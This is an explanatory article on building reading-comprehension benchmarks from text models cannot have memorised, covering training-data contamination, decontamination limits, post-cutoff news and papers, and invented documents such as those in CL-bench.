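# Building benchmarks from freshly written documents that models cannot have memorised

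## Why a reading test needs text the model has never seen

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. In a reading-comprehension benchmark, each task gives the model a passage, called the reference document, and a question about it. A marking procedure then compares the model's reply with a reference answer. Much everyday use also requires the model to answer from a given text, such as when a company connects a chatbot to its internal manuals or a customer uploads a contract and asks about the notice period.

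It is impossible to tell from a correct answer alone whether the model found it in the document or remembered it from training. If the document is a Wikipedia article and the model trained on Wikipedia, the score measures an unknown mixture of reading and memory. One solution is to base the test on documents that no model can have seen in training. This can be expensive, and the argument for it depends on how models learn facts and how poorly developers can keep particular facts out.

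### How facts get into a model

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, an early stage that takes up most of the computing. In this stage, it repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Few developers publish what that text is. One exception is the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Four of the six trained on 22 trillion tokens each, from sources that include Wikipedia, Stack Exchange, patents, court documents, medical abstracts and several crawls of the web. The team also added public web datasets. About three quarters of the tokens it kept from these are machine-made rephrasings, translations and question-answer pairs that other developers generated from web pages. A fact that someone posted once can therefore reach the model several times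 in different words, sometimes already as a question with its answer.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and inserted passages about things that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times in identical words, some ten times in fresh paraphrases, and some only once. At each step, the researchers measured how much probability the model assigned to the right words in a sentence copied from the passage, in a paraphrase of that sentence, and in a statement that combined several sentences. Each exposure raised all three probabilities at once, the copied sentence most and the combined statement least, and part of the gain then faded. When the passages had been paraphrased, the copied sentence's advantage over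 the paraphrased one almost disappeared. The experiment shows how exposure makes the right words more probable, but not how many exposures a model needs before it can answer correctly.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) comes closer to question answering. Small Qwen3 models trained repeatedly on one sentence often gave roughly the right answer but not the exact one, so they scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking. Training on restatements, questions and implications of the same fact cut that gap to 3 or 4 points. Web text and rephrased versions of it supply this kind of varied restatement.

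In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references and found that recall improved with the number of a model's parameters and with how much of the training data concerned the topic. Those two quantities explained 60% of the variance in recall across 16 of the models. This is a problem for a reading test, because memory will help most on well-known subjects and will help the largest models more than the small ones.

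### What a test item looks like

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) became a standard example of a reading test. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, read a paragraph of Wikipedia, wrote up to five questions about it in their own words, and highlighted the shortest stretch of text that answered each one. They wrote 107,785 questions on 536 articles. For example, one paragraph describes precipitation as condensed water vapour that "falls under gravity". One question about it is what causes precipitation to fall, and the reference answer is "gravity".

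A schoolchild could answer this question without the paragraph, but that did little harm in 2016, because the paper's baseline system was a logistic regression over features such as matching words and had almost no general knowledge. Present-day models have plenty. The choice of articles makes the problem worse, because Rajpurkar and colleagues drew them from the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank, a measure of how heavily other pages link to a page. Those articles probably cover the subjects that appear most often in the training data of a web-trained model.

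A tester can check whether a benchmark measures reading by asking a model the same questions with the reference document, which gives the open-book score, and without it, which gives the closed-book score. If the questions can only be answered by reading, the closed-book score should be close to zero. Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) commissioned nearly 18,000 invented documents from paid writers for *RepLiQA*. They also tested models on TriviaQA, an older benchmark with Wikipedia documents, and found that the models did about as well without the documents as with them.

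### What can leak

Contamination means that a model's training data contains test items, or the text or facts behind them. Some papers define it more narrowly. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), for example, limits the term to benchmark examples "or their close variants". A reading test needs the broader definition because a model can learn an answer from its training data in three ways, which the gravity question illustrates. In an item leak, the training data contains the question with its answer, perhaps because someone uploaded a copy of SQuAD to a code-sharing site. In a document leak, it contains the Wikipedia paragraph without the question. In a fact leak, it contains neither, but does contain another page that explains in different words why rain falls.

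Developers usually defend against memorisation with decontamination, which means searching the training data for test items and deleting what matches. The K2 Team looked for runs of eight tokens that also occur in benchmark items, extended each match as far as it would go, and deleted every document whose overlap scored 0.85 or higher. The team reports deleting 88,625 documents, and most of the matches were near-exact copies. It acknowledges that paraphrased or translated items "will not be found".

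Developers also wouldn't want such a filter to remove much more text. To close SQuAD's document leaks, a developer would have to remove 536 prominent Wikipedia articles from the training data, along with every mirror and excerpt. Closing its fact leaks would also mean removing everything else on the same subjects, which would leave the model with no knowledge of basic topics such as rain.

Even for test items, decontamination filters miss a great deal. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched training data of the open model Olmo 3 for what they call semantic duplicates, which are training examples that set the same task as a test item in different words or supply the idea needed to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a test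 from the programming-contest site CodeForces. They then ran published decontamination methods on the duplicates, including those used for GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The best single method caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the methods together caught 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues used MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, to test whether such duplicates raise scores. They trained a model further on data that included machine-written duplicates of some MuSR items, at the rate they estimated for real training data (4 in 10,000). Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR items whose duplicates the model had not seen. This shows that exposure at that rate can raise scores, but they had found no duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data, so it does not show that Olmo's MuSR score had been inflated.

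*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) ranked 47 public models on four popular benchmarks, first by their ordinary scores and then by scores corrected using paraphrased questions. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, so contamination may matter less than the general alarm suggests to someone who only wants to know which model is better. But a reading test should also measure how well a model reads, and inflation makes that measurement wrong even when every model gets the same boost. Correcting by paraphrase also misses fact leaks, because a model that has already learned why rain falls will answer the reworded question as well as the original.

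### A benchmark that its main user gave up

The clearest recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the code before it was fixed, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. Developers had quoted SWE-bench Verified scores with nearly every major model release. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explained why the company had stopped reporting them.

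One reason was leakage. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns per task. Each could reproduce the original human repair, or details of the task description word for word, for at least some tasks. Gemini did so when given little more than a task's identification number, and Claude quoted a programmer's comment from the repaired file. GPT-5 had the correct solution and could have given the other models hints, so OpenAI had a second model check the strongest cases for this, and staff reviewed the cases OpenAI published. OpenAI does not say how many tasks were affected.

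Those are leaks of the item or of the code behind it. The next example is a leaked fact, which is harder to filter out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had thought almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a parameter named `edit_only` that the task description does not specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. OpenAI traces this to Django's release notes, a document that any programmer would want a coding model to have learned.

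The other reason was faulty tasks. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve reliably, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. Some tests rejected correct repairs because they required a detail such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that the description left out. The percentage applies only to this sample of troublesome tasks, but the faulty ones number about 82, or roughly one in six of the whole benchmark. Faulty tests also increase the advantage of memorisation, since a model that remembers the original repair can pass an unreasonable test that an equally skilled model without the memory would fail.

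OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder leaks, but has since withdrawn the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the successor's tasks are broken. It attributes much of the problem to the source of the tasks, since programmers wrote the descriptions and tests to collaborate with one another, often over long exchanges, and never meant them as exam questions. The company now asks for benchmarks that experienced developers write for the purpose.

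### Marking the answers

Reading tests have a milder form of the same marking problem. Most reference answers are short and most models give long replies, so markers need a rule for comparing the two. The common rules compare words. Exact match gives 1 if the reply is identical to the reference answer, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles, and 0 otherwise. Recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the reply. Precision is the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference answer. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

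*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a question about where the band One Direction are from, with the reference answer "London, England". The first sentence-length reply below comes from the paper, and the last two replies are additions to its example.

| Reply | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
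|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, England | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One Direction are from London, England | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One Direction are from either London, England, or Dublin, Ireland | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Manchester, England | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Exact match marks a correct answer wrong if it is written as a full sentence, and F1 can give that sentence the same score as an answer that names the wrong city. Recall gives the sentence full marks, but it does the same for a reply that hedges between the right country and a wrong one, because extra words never lower recall. A model that copied out the whole reference document would score a recall of 1 on every question whose answer is a phrase in it.

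Recall is still used because exact match and F1 do worse on models that give long replies. Adlakha and colleagues had people judge 1,200 replies, of which 961 were correct. Exact match accepted 22% of the correct ones. Average recall was 0.85 on correct replies and 0.23 on incorrect ones; the corresponding F1 averages were 0.45 and 0.10. GPT-4 as a marker separated the two groups slightly better than recall but cost more. Monteiro and colleagues therefore report recall and F1 for RepLiQA. They note that a wrong reply can still earn some recall by sharing a few words with the reference answer, so a closed-book score above zero does not prove that the model has memorised the document. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) calls the recall measure "insufficiently informative" on RepLiQA and uses a language model as marker instead.

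### Where unseen text can come from

The choice of text comes first because a benchmark builder can't repair the problem once a document has gone into training data. If a marking rule turns out to be poor, the builder can replace it years later and mark the old replies again.

The easiest source of unseen text is anything written after the model's training cutoff, the date after which, according to its developer, the training data contains nothing. Newspapers publish such text every day, but a new article repeats many old facts, and it stops being new once a model with a later cutoff is released. Unpublished text, such as a firm's internal records, stays out of web crawls as long as its owner keeps it private, but the facts in it may be public, and the owner may not let anyone else see the test. The remaining option is an invented document, a realistic text about people, places, organisations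 or events that do not exist. This is the only source that by design keeps its facts out of the model's training data, because older pages cannot contain facts that someone has just invented.

A builder who invents documents must decide whether people or a language model should write them, and how much of the real world to leave in. A document with nothing familiar in it would be unlike most of what people ask models to read. The questions also need checking, because a model can still guess a sensible answer about an invented document. The builder must then decide how many documents to produce within the budget and what a score on them will be evidence for. Because the next web crawl could collect a published test, the builder must also decide how much of it to release and when.

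## Using real documents published after the training cutoff

The benchmark builder picks a source that dates its documents, such as a newspaper or a preprint server, and keeps only documents published after the latest stated training cutoff among the models being tested. People or a language model then write questions about these documents. New models keep being released with later cutoffs, so the builder has to repeat the procedure on a schedule.

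Establishing when a document first became public takes work. For *BioStudyBench*, Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) wanted biomedical papers newer than the cutoffs of eight current models, so they began with 404,019 records from the PubMed database that first became public between July and September 2026. They dated each paper by its earliest appearance, which removed 95 candidates that had already circulated as preprints. They also found records dated 1 January only because the exact day and month were missing. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a related problem on news sites, where a live blog keeps its original date as new text is added. Builders of reading tests should also watch for the reverse problem, an old page that gets a new date when edited.

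### From news quizzes to automatic pipelines

The earliest of these benchmarks used questions written by journalists. In *RealTime QA*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) posted about 30 multiple-choice questions every Saturday from the weekly news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week. Developers had a week to submit answers, and their systems could search the web. Roughly one in ten questions did not need recent information. For example, one mentioned that Microsoft had just retired Internet Explorer and asked what year the browser first appeared.

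Li, Guerin and Lin (2023) built *LatestEval* from scientific preprints, BBC articles and software manuals collected from a single week of July 2023. They used GPT-4 and a set of templates to pick out a key statement in each text, such as a definition, and write a question about it. They then replaced the statement with a placeholder, so that a model would have to infer the answer from the rest of the passage. GPT-4 wrote most of the 6,899 questions. Human raters checked 783 of them and found that 4.5% had a reference answer that strayed from the text and that 5.7% had become unanswerable once the statement was removed. Models sometimes guessed the right answer to these unanswerable questions, so part of the benchmark was testing prior knowledge instead of reading.

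In *LiveBench*, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) applied the schedule to a wider range of abilities. Their 1,000 questions include mathematics and programming as well as language tasks, such as correcting typos planted in a recent abstract or putting a new film's shuffled plot summary back in order. Each update replaces about a sixth of the questions, and the newest stay private for a month. LiveBench is still running, and *Position* (2026), a paper about the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, analysed its results for 58 models.

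Paying someone to read a whole novel before writing questions is expensive, so for *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) recruited 23 people who had already read recent novels. These readers wrote the 1,001 pairs of claims in the NoCha ("a novel challenge") benchmark, which covers four classics and 63 novels from 2023 and 2024. Each pair has a true claim and a false one about the same event or character, and a model earns credit only if it judges both correctly, so random guessing scores 25%. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 55.8%. Other people who had read the same books agreed with 148 of 152 labels.

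By 2025 and 2026, language models were doing most of the routine work of building these benchmarks. *OKBench* (2025), which generates questions automatically and on demand, describes RealTimeQA as limited by its reliance on outside quizzes and a weekly schedule. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026), in *LiveNewsBench*, start from Wikipedia's list of current events and search about 100 approved news outlets for articles from three days before each event to eleven days after it. GPT-5.1 writes a question that requires more than one of these articles, along with its answer, and then answers the question again from the same articles. The pipeline keeps the question only if the two answers agree and the question passes a further check against the guidelines. A human checker still rejected about 15% of the questions that had passed every automatic check. Each release costs about $700, and the team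 plans a new one every quarter.

LiveNewsBench tests web search. The model has to find the articles itself, so the score without search stands in for the closed-book score. Zhang and colleagues report scores without search between 3.5% and 21.5%. GPT-5.2 scored 72.2% without search on FreshQA, an older benchmark that keeps the same 600 questions and updates their answers. Replacing the questions therefore protects a test from memorisation much better than replacing only the answers.

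Two recent benchmarks do without stored answers, and the second also does without questions. In *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026), each question refers to a relative date, such as "yesterday", and comes with a program that fetches the current answer from a website during the test. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) measures how well a model predicts new text. If a model assigns a document the probability *p*, an ideal code based on the model needs −log₂ *p* bits to store it, and the score is that number as a percentage of the document's original size. Tan and colleagues scored 80 models this way on 7,000 texts from July 2026. The test is easy to renew, but predicting a news story well doesn't show that a model can answer a question about it.

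### Where a model's knowledge ends

All these benchmarks rely on stated cutoffs. In *NEOQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how a benchmark of real news ages before they built one from invented news. They extended RealTimeQA to September 2024 and gave its four-option questions to GPT-4 Turbo without any articles. The model did better on older questions, and its accuracy fell sharply around March 2023, although OpenAI stated its cutoff as December 2023. Accuracy on later news stayed above the 25% expected from random guessing. Glockner and colleagues attribute this to common sense, which helps a model rule out implausible options even when its training data doesn't cover the event.

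To explain the early fall, they cite *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), which showed that a model can have different effective cutoffs for different kinds of source. Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity, which is low when the model predicts the text well, on every version. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. RedPajama, an open model, had a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia in its training data, but it predicted the versions from mid-2019 best.

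Because RedPajama's training data is public, Cheng and colleagues could look for the cause. A web crawl from 2023 contains a lot of older text, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Developers try to delete duplicates, but their tools miss copies that differ in details such as spacing or citation numbers. As a result, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023. The Pile, an earlier dataset, includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times by design, and models trained on it matched that date exactly.

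On New York Times articles, however, which change little after publication, the models that Cheng and colleagues tested got worse at about their stated cutoff. RealTimeQA's questions are also about news, so old copies of web pages may not explain why GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell nine months early. The questions may have become harder in 2023, since journalists do not keep the difficulty of a news quiz constant.

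The builder has to choose documents published after the latest date in the training data, even if the model's effective cutoff is earlier. RedPajama's best match was mid-2019, but it had trained on a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, so a test built from 2021 articles would have been contaminated. A stated cutoff may not give that latest date, because later stages of training could include newer text, as Li and colleagues point out for BioStudyBench.

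Some developers don't state a training cutoff, so testers have to estimate one. *LLMLagBench* (2025) uses questions about dated events to estimate when a model's answers stop being accurate, which for Grok-4 was late 2024. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports a simpler check, in which researchers prompted GPT-4o mini about its knowledge of each of 20 events they hoped to use. They discarded 12 because the responses indicated reliable knowledge of them. Any benchmark builder could easily copy this check, but it depends on the model's self-reports.

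A fall in scores at the cutoff is also an unreliable sign of memorisation. In *Test of Time* (2025), three models answered multiple-choice questions drawn from Wikipedia's current events and scored between 1.04 and 7.59 percentage points lower on events after their cutoffs. But when another model reworded the questions without changing the answers, GPT-4 scored 2.81 points higher on the later events than on the earlier ones. Builders therefore have good reason not to treat the absence of a fall as proof that a test is clean.

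### New articles about old facts

Even if the training cutoff were exact, articles published after it would still contain old facts. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, measured how common this is in automated fact-checking, where a system searches the web for evidence about a claim and gives a verdict. They collected 901 claims published between October and December 2025, each with an article by professional fact-checkers.

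To estimate what a model already knew about a claim, He and colleagues had it write a fact-checking article from memory. GPT-4o mini then listed the pieces of evidence in that article and in the professional one. An algorithm paired the two lists to maximise total similarity, and the claim's score was this total divided by the number of pieces in the professional article. They used three measures of similarity, one comparing words and two comparing meaning, and flagged a claim as potentially contaminated for a model if its score passed the threshold on all three.

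Next, they ran each model inside a fact-checking system with web search and compared its results on flagged and unflagged claims. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three possible verdicts (supported, refuted and not enough evidence).

| Model | Stated cutoff | Claims flagged | Macro-F1 on flagged claims | Macro-F1 on other claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | 17.09% | 57.68% | 52.81% |
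| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | 22.97% | 56.41% | 46.82% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | January 2025 | 22.86% | 61.07% | 52.50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | January 2025 | 20.09% | 61.22% | 49.88% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | unknown | 20.31% | 54.79% | 52.57% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | unknown | 29.30% | 57.48% | 47.16% |

The procedure flagged more claims for GPT-4o mini than for GPT-5.2, even though GPT-4o mini's stated cutoff is almost two years earlier and falls two years before the claims appeared. Leaked copies of the new articles are therefore an unlikely cause. The examples suggest fact leaks instead. One claim from November 2025 was about a law that Ronald Reagan signed in 1986. Another, from Christmas Day 2025, was that an English town had cancelled its fireworks so that a walrus could sleep, which happened in Scarborough in 2022. A third claim, that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028,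 was new, but a model can refute it if it knows that he was born in 2006 and that senators must be at least 30.

The flagged shares are estimates. He and colleagues had two annotators judge 180 claims, and the two meaning-based measures agreed with the annotators 75.6% and 82.2% of the time. The score gaps, which reach 11.34 points, are harder to interpret because claims about well-documented old facts may be easier to check on the web, whatever the model remembers. He and colleagues found that two of the models explored fewer alternative lines of search on flagged claims, which could reflect either memorisation or easier checking. They also report that contamination can change the ranking, since GPT-5.2 rises from third place on the flagged claims to first on the others. But its lead over the next two models is at most 0.31 points, and each model had its own set of flagged claims.

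### Choosing the articles

The builder should therefore choose articles by the date of the event as well as the date of publication. A report of last week's court ruling contains new facts, while an anniversary piece, a profile or an explanation of an old law mostly repeats older pages. Long-running topics carry a similar risk. In the misinformation study, more than half the false claims about events such as the 2024 Baltimore bridge collapse had no basis in what GPT-4o mini reported knowing. The share was only 17% for the 2024 Davos meeting of the World Economic Forum, which was already the subject of much older conspiracy stories.

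A model may be able to answer a question drawn from a new article without having read the article. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) uses news from 17 and 18 November 2025 to produce 200 questions about facts specific to an article and 200 general questions on the articles' themes, which a model can answer without them. According to the paper, earlier reports may also have foreshadowed some of the events. This is a problem with product launches and elections, which newspapers write about for months beforehand. The builder can avoid it by asking about something nobody could have known in advance, such as the vote count or the reason for a delay.

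The answer should also be hard to predict. Zhang and colleagues looked at the questions that models had answered correctly without search. One asked which US agency had carried out a strike on a Venezuelan dock, and many leading models inferred that it was the CIA from the agency's long history of covert operations.

Li and colleagues measured the same effect on a larger scale for BioStudyBench. They gave GPT-6 Sol only the research questions of 2,131 papers published after its cutoff. Where a paper had found an effect, the model predicted its direction and statistical significance 83% of the time. The model reported no knowledge of 85% of all the findings, and its success rate was nearly the same for papers from July, August and September, so its success probably didn't come from remembering leaked papers. It mostly predicted that studies would find an effect, and it matched only 16% of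 the findings of no effect. Surprising results therefore make better benchmark questions than expected ones.

This kind of selection discards most of the candidates. Only 154 of the 901 fact-checking claims were clean for all six models on all three measures. Li and colleagues removed the papers whose findings GPT-6 Sol had predicted, and after a further automatic review, 35 of the 2,131 remained. Practical requirements, such as access to the data, cut these to 25. A builder who needs hundreds of questions will probably need to collect many times as many articles.

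### Advantages and costs

The unique advantage of real documents is that people wrote them to inform or entertain readers, not to test a model. They contain real errors and ambiguities, along with the digressions, unexplained names and conflicting figures that people meet in their own reading. A wrong answer about a medical study or a court ruling is also the sort of mistake that would matter in use.

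Real documents are also cheap, because the builder does not pay for the writing. The 67 books in NoCha contain about 6.6 million words, far more than a research group could afford to commission, and the whole dataset cost $3,330.

The main drawback is that the test expires. Zhang and colleagues published their benchmark in February 2026 with test questions about events in November and December 2025. By October, five of the eight models in BioStudyBench had stated cutoffs in 2026, so those events may already be in their training data. BioStudyBench will also expire once cutoffs pass September 2026. The newest models are the hardest to test, because little has appeared since their cutoffs. *ORQA* (2026), a benchmark of professional knowledge, reports that its samples of material published after the cutoff are small for these models.

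Renewing a test's questions keeps it unseen but makes its scores hard to compare over time. White and colleagues found a rank correlation above 0.997 between successive versions of LiveBench, but those versions shared most of their questions, since the first update added 90 and the second replaced 132 out of 1,000. Average scores fell by about 1.2% across the updates, and the team replaces the easiest tasks early, so a later score of 60 may reflect more ability than an earlier one. Benchmark maintainers can correct for this by running older models again on each new version, as White and colleagues do for 40 to 50 models, but this takes money and works only while the older models remain available.

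Copyright restricts what a benchmark's builder can share. Karpinska and colleagues do not release the full NoCha dataset, partly because the novels are under copyright. Their public sample uses classic novels, which were probably in the models' training data, so outsiders can see the test's format but cannot repeat it on novels the models have not seen. Copyright probably also affected the results, since two Gemini models gave no verdict in about 48% of cases, often returning an error message about prohibited content.

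Language models also now write some of the text on the web. An article that a model drafted last week has a new date, but much of it may restate what the model learned from older pages, which brings old facts back into the test. Similar models may also find the article unusually easy to predict, which would distort a compression score more than a score on questions about specific events. Publication dates cannot filter out these articles, so the builder has to rely on sources whose reporters gather new facts themselves.

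### Documents that were never published

Some real documents have never been on the web, including a company's manuals, contracts, meeting notes and support tickets. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) presents a benchmark for AI systems that work with such files, but none of its documents come from a real company. Roig fills a database with invented parties, dates and amounts and uses templates to turn them into documents such as leases, so that the answers are known from the start without annotation.

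A company that wants to use its own files can follow much the same procedure as for published text, with employees who know the documents writing the questions. The cutoff matters less, because a file from 2019 works as well as a new one if it has never left the company. But the builder still has to check whether the facts are public elsewhere. A sales figure in an internal memo may also be in the annual report, and a safety manual may repeat a supplier's public instructions. Private files can also become public. An internal email may become evidence in a lawsuit, and some training data, such as the K2 Team's, includes court documents.

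Privacy limits the test because the company's files may contain personal data about staff and customers, or information it has promised a client to protect. Testing a model hosted by its developer means sending the developer these documents, so the company needs either an agreement that forbids storing or training on them, or a model it can run on its own computers. Blacking out names and amounts reduces the risk but removes many of the details that make good questions. Replacing them instead takes careful work, because the replacements must be consistent across hundreds of linked files.

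The test usually has to stay inside the company, so outsiders cannot check the reference answers and other developers cannot run their models on it. This matters little to a company choosing a model for its own files, but it rules out most such tests as public benchmarks.

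## Inventing a document: what to make up and what to keep real

An invented document has to keep physics, common sense and ordinary language as they are, but every fact that a question asks for must be available only from the document. Otherwise, a model could answer from memory. Changing the basics as well, for example by making objects fall upwards or using "doctor" to mean a kind of boat, would force a reader to learn new physics and vocabulary before attempting the questions.

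In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) replace facts tied to a named person, place or organisation, such as the years in which Barack Obama was president, and keep everything else, including arithmetic, physical laws and the idea of a university. To test the method, they had a language model produce the same documents in two versions, one with real names and one with invented names and shifted dates. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, for example, became Caleb Ardent. Each version came with 1,200 matching questions that combined facts from several documents. Without the documents, six models had an F1 of about 20 out of 100 on the real-name questions and close to zero on the others. The sentences and the reasoning were the same in both versions, so changing the names and dates was enough to stop the models from answering from memory.

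In a scientific document, the answer often depends on measurements instead of names. In one task from CL-bench, a benchmark from Tencent and Fudan University, the model is given a table of an electron's positions as it spirals through a magnetic field and has to calculate the angle at which it entered. The formula is standard physics, but the positions needed to get the answer, 27.0°, are only in the table.

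### Three routes to new content

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) released CL-bench in February to test whether models can learn from a document and apply what they learned. It has 500 documents, 1,899 tasks and 31,607 rubrics, which are yes-or-no criteria that an expert writes for marking a free-form answer. To get new content, the experts invented it, altered real content, or chose real content that was obscure or very recent.

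Wholly fictional content includes the law of an invented country, with its own principles and precedents, and a new programming language. It tests whether a model can learn and apply facts when it has no competing memory of them. The model's training data still covers what courts and contracts are, so the questions have to be about details that an ordinary legal education would not settle. Asking how many days a tenant has to contest a fine is much better than asking whether the invented country punishes theft, which tests very little.

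Altered content changes something real, such as a historical event, a scientific definition or a technical specification. This also tests whether a model will override what it already knows, which is a different ability from learning something new. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls this situation a context-memory conflict. Suppose a document gives the boiling point of water at sea level as 90 °C and the model answers 100 °C. The model may have missed the sentence, or it may have found it and reasonably treated it as a misprint, but the score is the same in both cases. A builder who uses altered facts should at least instruct the model to answer according to the document.

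*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that when models saw only a document that contradicted their memory, they nearly always followed it, at rates of 95% or more in almost every condition. It treats separately the case where a model has already committed to its own answer earlier in the conversation. In all five models tested, better-known facts were harder for the document to override. Earlier work reviewed in *Memory vs. Context?* found that models' behaviour depends strongly on how coherent the contradicting evidence is. An expert who changes the date of a battle should therefore also change the ages, anniversaries and treaties that follow from it. Otherwise the document will contradict itself as well as the model's memory, and the answer will depend partly on which passage the model follows.

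Altering a document can remove the advantage of having memorised it. The AllSpark Team's *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) describes a model that answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without seeing it. After the team had another model rewrite the standard with new names and numbers, the score without the document fell to nearly zero. Renaming also reduces the conflict between the document and the model's memory, because a model has no memories of an invented person like Caleb Ardent. It is better to change the names along with the facts if the benchmark is meant to test whether a model can read a document, rather than whether it will follow the document over its own memory.

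Niche and very recent content, such as new research, product manuals and the literature of a narrow profession, is the closest to what people read, but also the most likely to have been in training data. One CL-bench document is Ontario's regulation on lifts and other elevating devices, and the task is to identify the corporation it keeps referring to. GPT-5.1 identified the corporation correctly, presumably from memory, but failed the task because it gave names that nobody could verify from the text and left out required quotations. Another task's rubric requires the well-known production budget of *Star Wars: The Force Awakens*.

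Public documents may make up most of the benchmark. In an unofficial audit, the AllSpark Team classified 277 of the 500 documents as public, 36 as modified public documents and 184 as fictional, with three unclear. Dou and colleagues call the design contamination-free, and GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of a sample of tasks without the documents. That score doesn't show that the facts were new to the model, because a task counts as solved only if the answer passes every rubric, and a model could know many of the facts and still fail. A builder who needs to guarantee that the facts are new should rely on fiction and assume that niche documents, like other real ones, will eventually stop being new to models.

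*CLBench-V* applies the same idea to documents with images, but it converts some existing public benchmarks alongside its newly built datasets. This creates a further risk that models have already memorised the answers, which stay the same in the new format. Its division of tasks is more useful, since it separately scores finding evidence in the document, applying new information and learning new knowledge.

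### How the experts built CL-bench

An expert first wrote or assembled a realistic document containing everything needed for the tasks. The expert then designed several tasks that depended on it, up to 12 for one document. Just over half the tasks belong to a sequence in which later tasks build on the solutions to earlier ones. Finally, the expert wrote the rubrics, an average of 16.6 per task, covering facts, calculations, completeness and format. This whole process took about 20 hours per document. GPT-5.1 marks the answers against the rubrics.

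Dou and colleagues sort the documents into four categories by what the model has to learn from them.

| Category | Examples of what the document supplies | Documents | Tasks | Mean input length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge reasoning | A fictional legal system, a new financial instrument | 190 | 663 | 8,300 |
| Rule system application | Rules of a new game, syntax of a new programming language | 140 | 566 | 12,200 |
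| Procedural task execution | A product manual, a workflow for organising a conference | 100 | 471 | 8,500 |
| Empirical discovery and simulation | Experimental data, a simulated environment | 70 | 199 | 16,700 |

In most of the benchmark, the document states a rule and the model applies it. In the last category, the model has to work out a pattern from data instead, and this was the hardest category for the models Dou and colleagues tested.

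Much of the new content concerns how to answer. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, classified the rubrics and found that 55.4% check whether the answer follows a local rule of form or procedure. Only 22.6% check which facts the answer states, and the rest were ambiguous. In their example, a manual requires anyone who finds a missing event number in a log to write the exact flag `Sequence_Gap_Warning`. A model might guess that it should report the gap, but it could not guess that wording. Arbitrary house rules like this are easy to invent and almost impossible to know in advance, but a builder who relies on them heavily will measure compliance with instructions more than understanding of the subject. Zhong and colleagues also found that the user's request alone revealed only 23.3% of these rules, so the model has to read the document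 to find most of them.

### Everyday material in CL-bench Life

CL-bench's documents are mostly professional and fairly well organised. In April 2026, many of the same researchers released a companion, *CL-bench Life* (Dou, Shen and colleagues, 2026), built from text that people accumulate without meaning to write a document. It has 405 tasks, each with its own material, and 5,348 rubrics. A third of the tasks use conversations, such as group chats and forum threads; a third use scattered notes and revision histories; and a third use records of behaviour, such as game logs, browsing histories and fitness data. The material averages 19,400 tokens per task, nearly twice the length of CL-bench's inputs.

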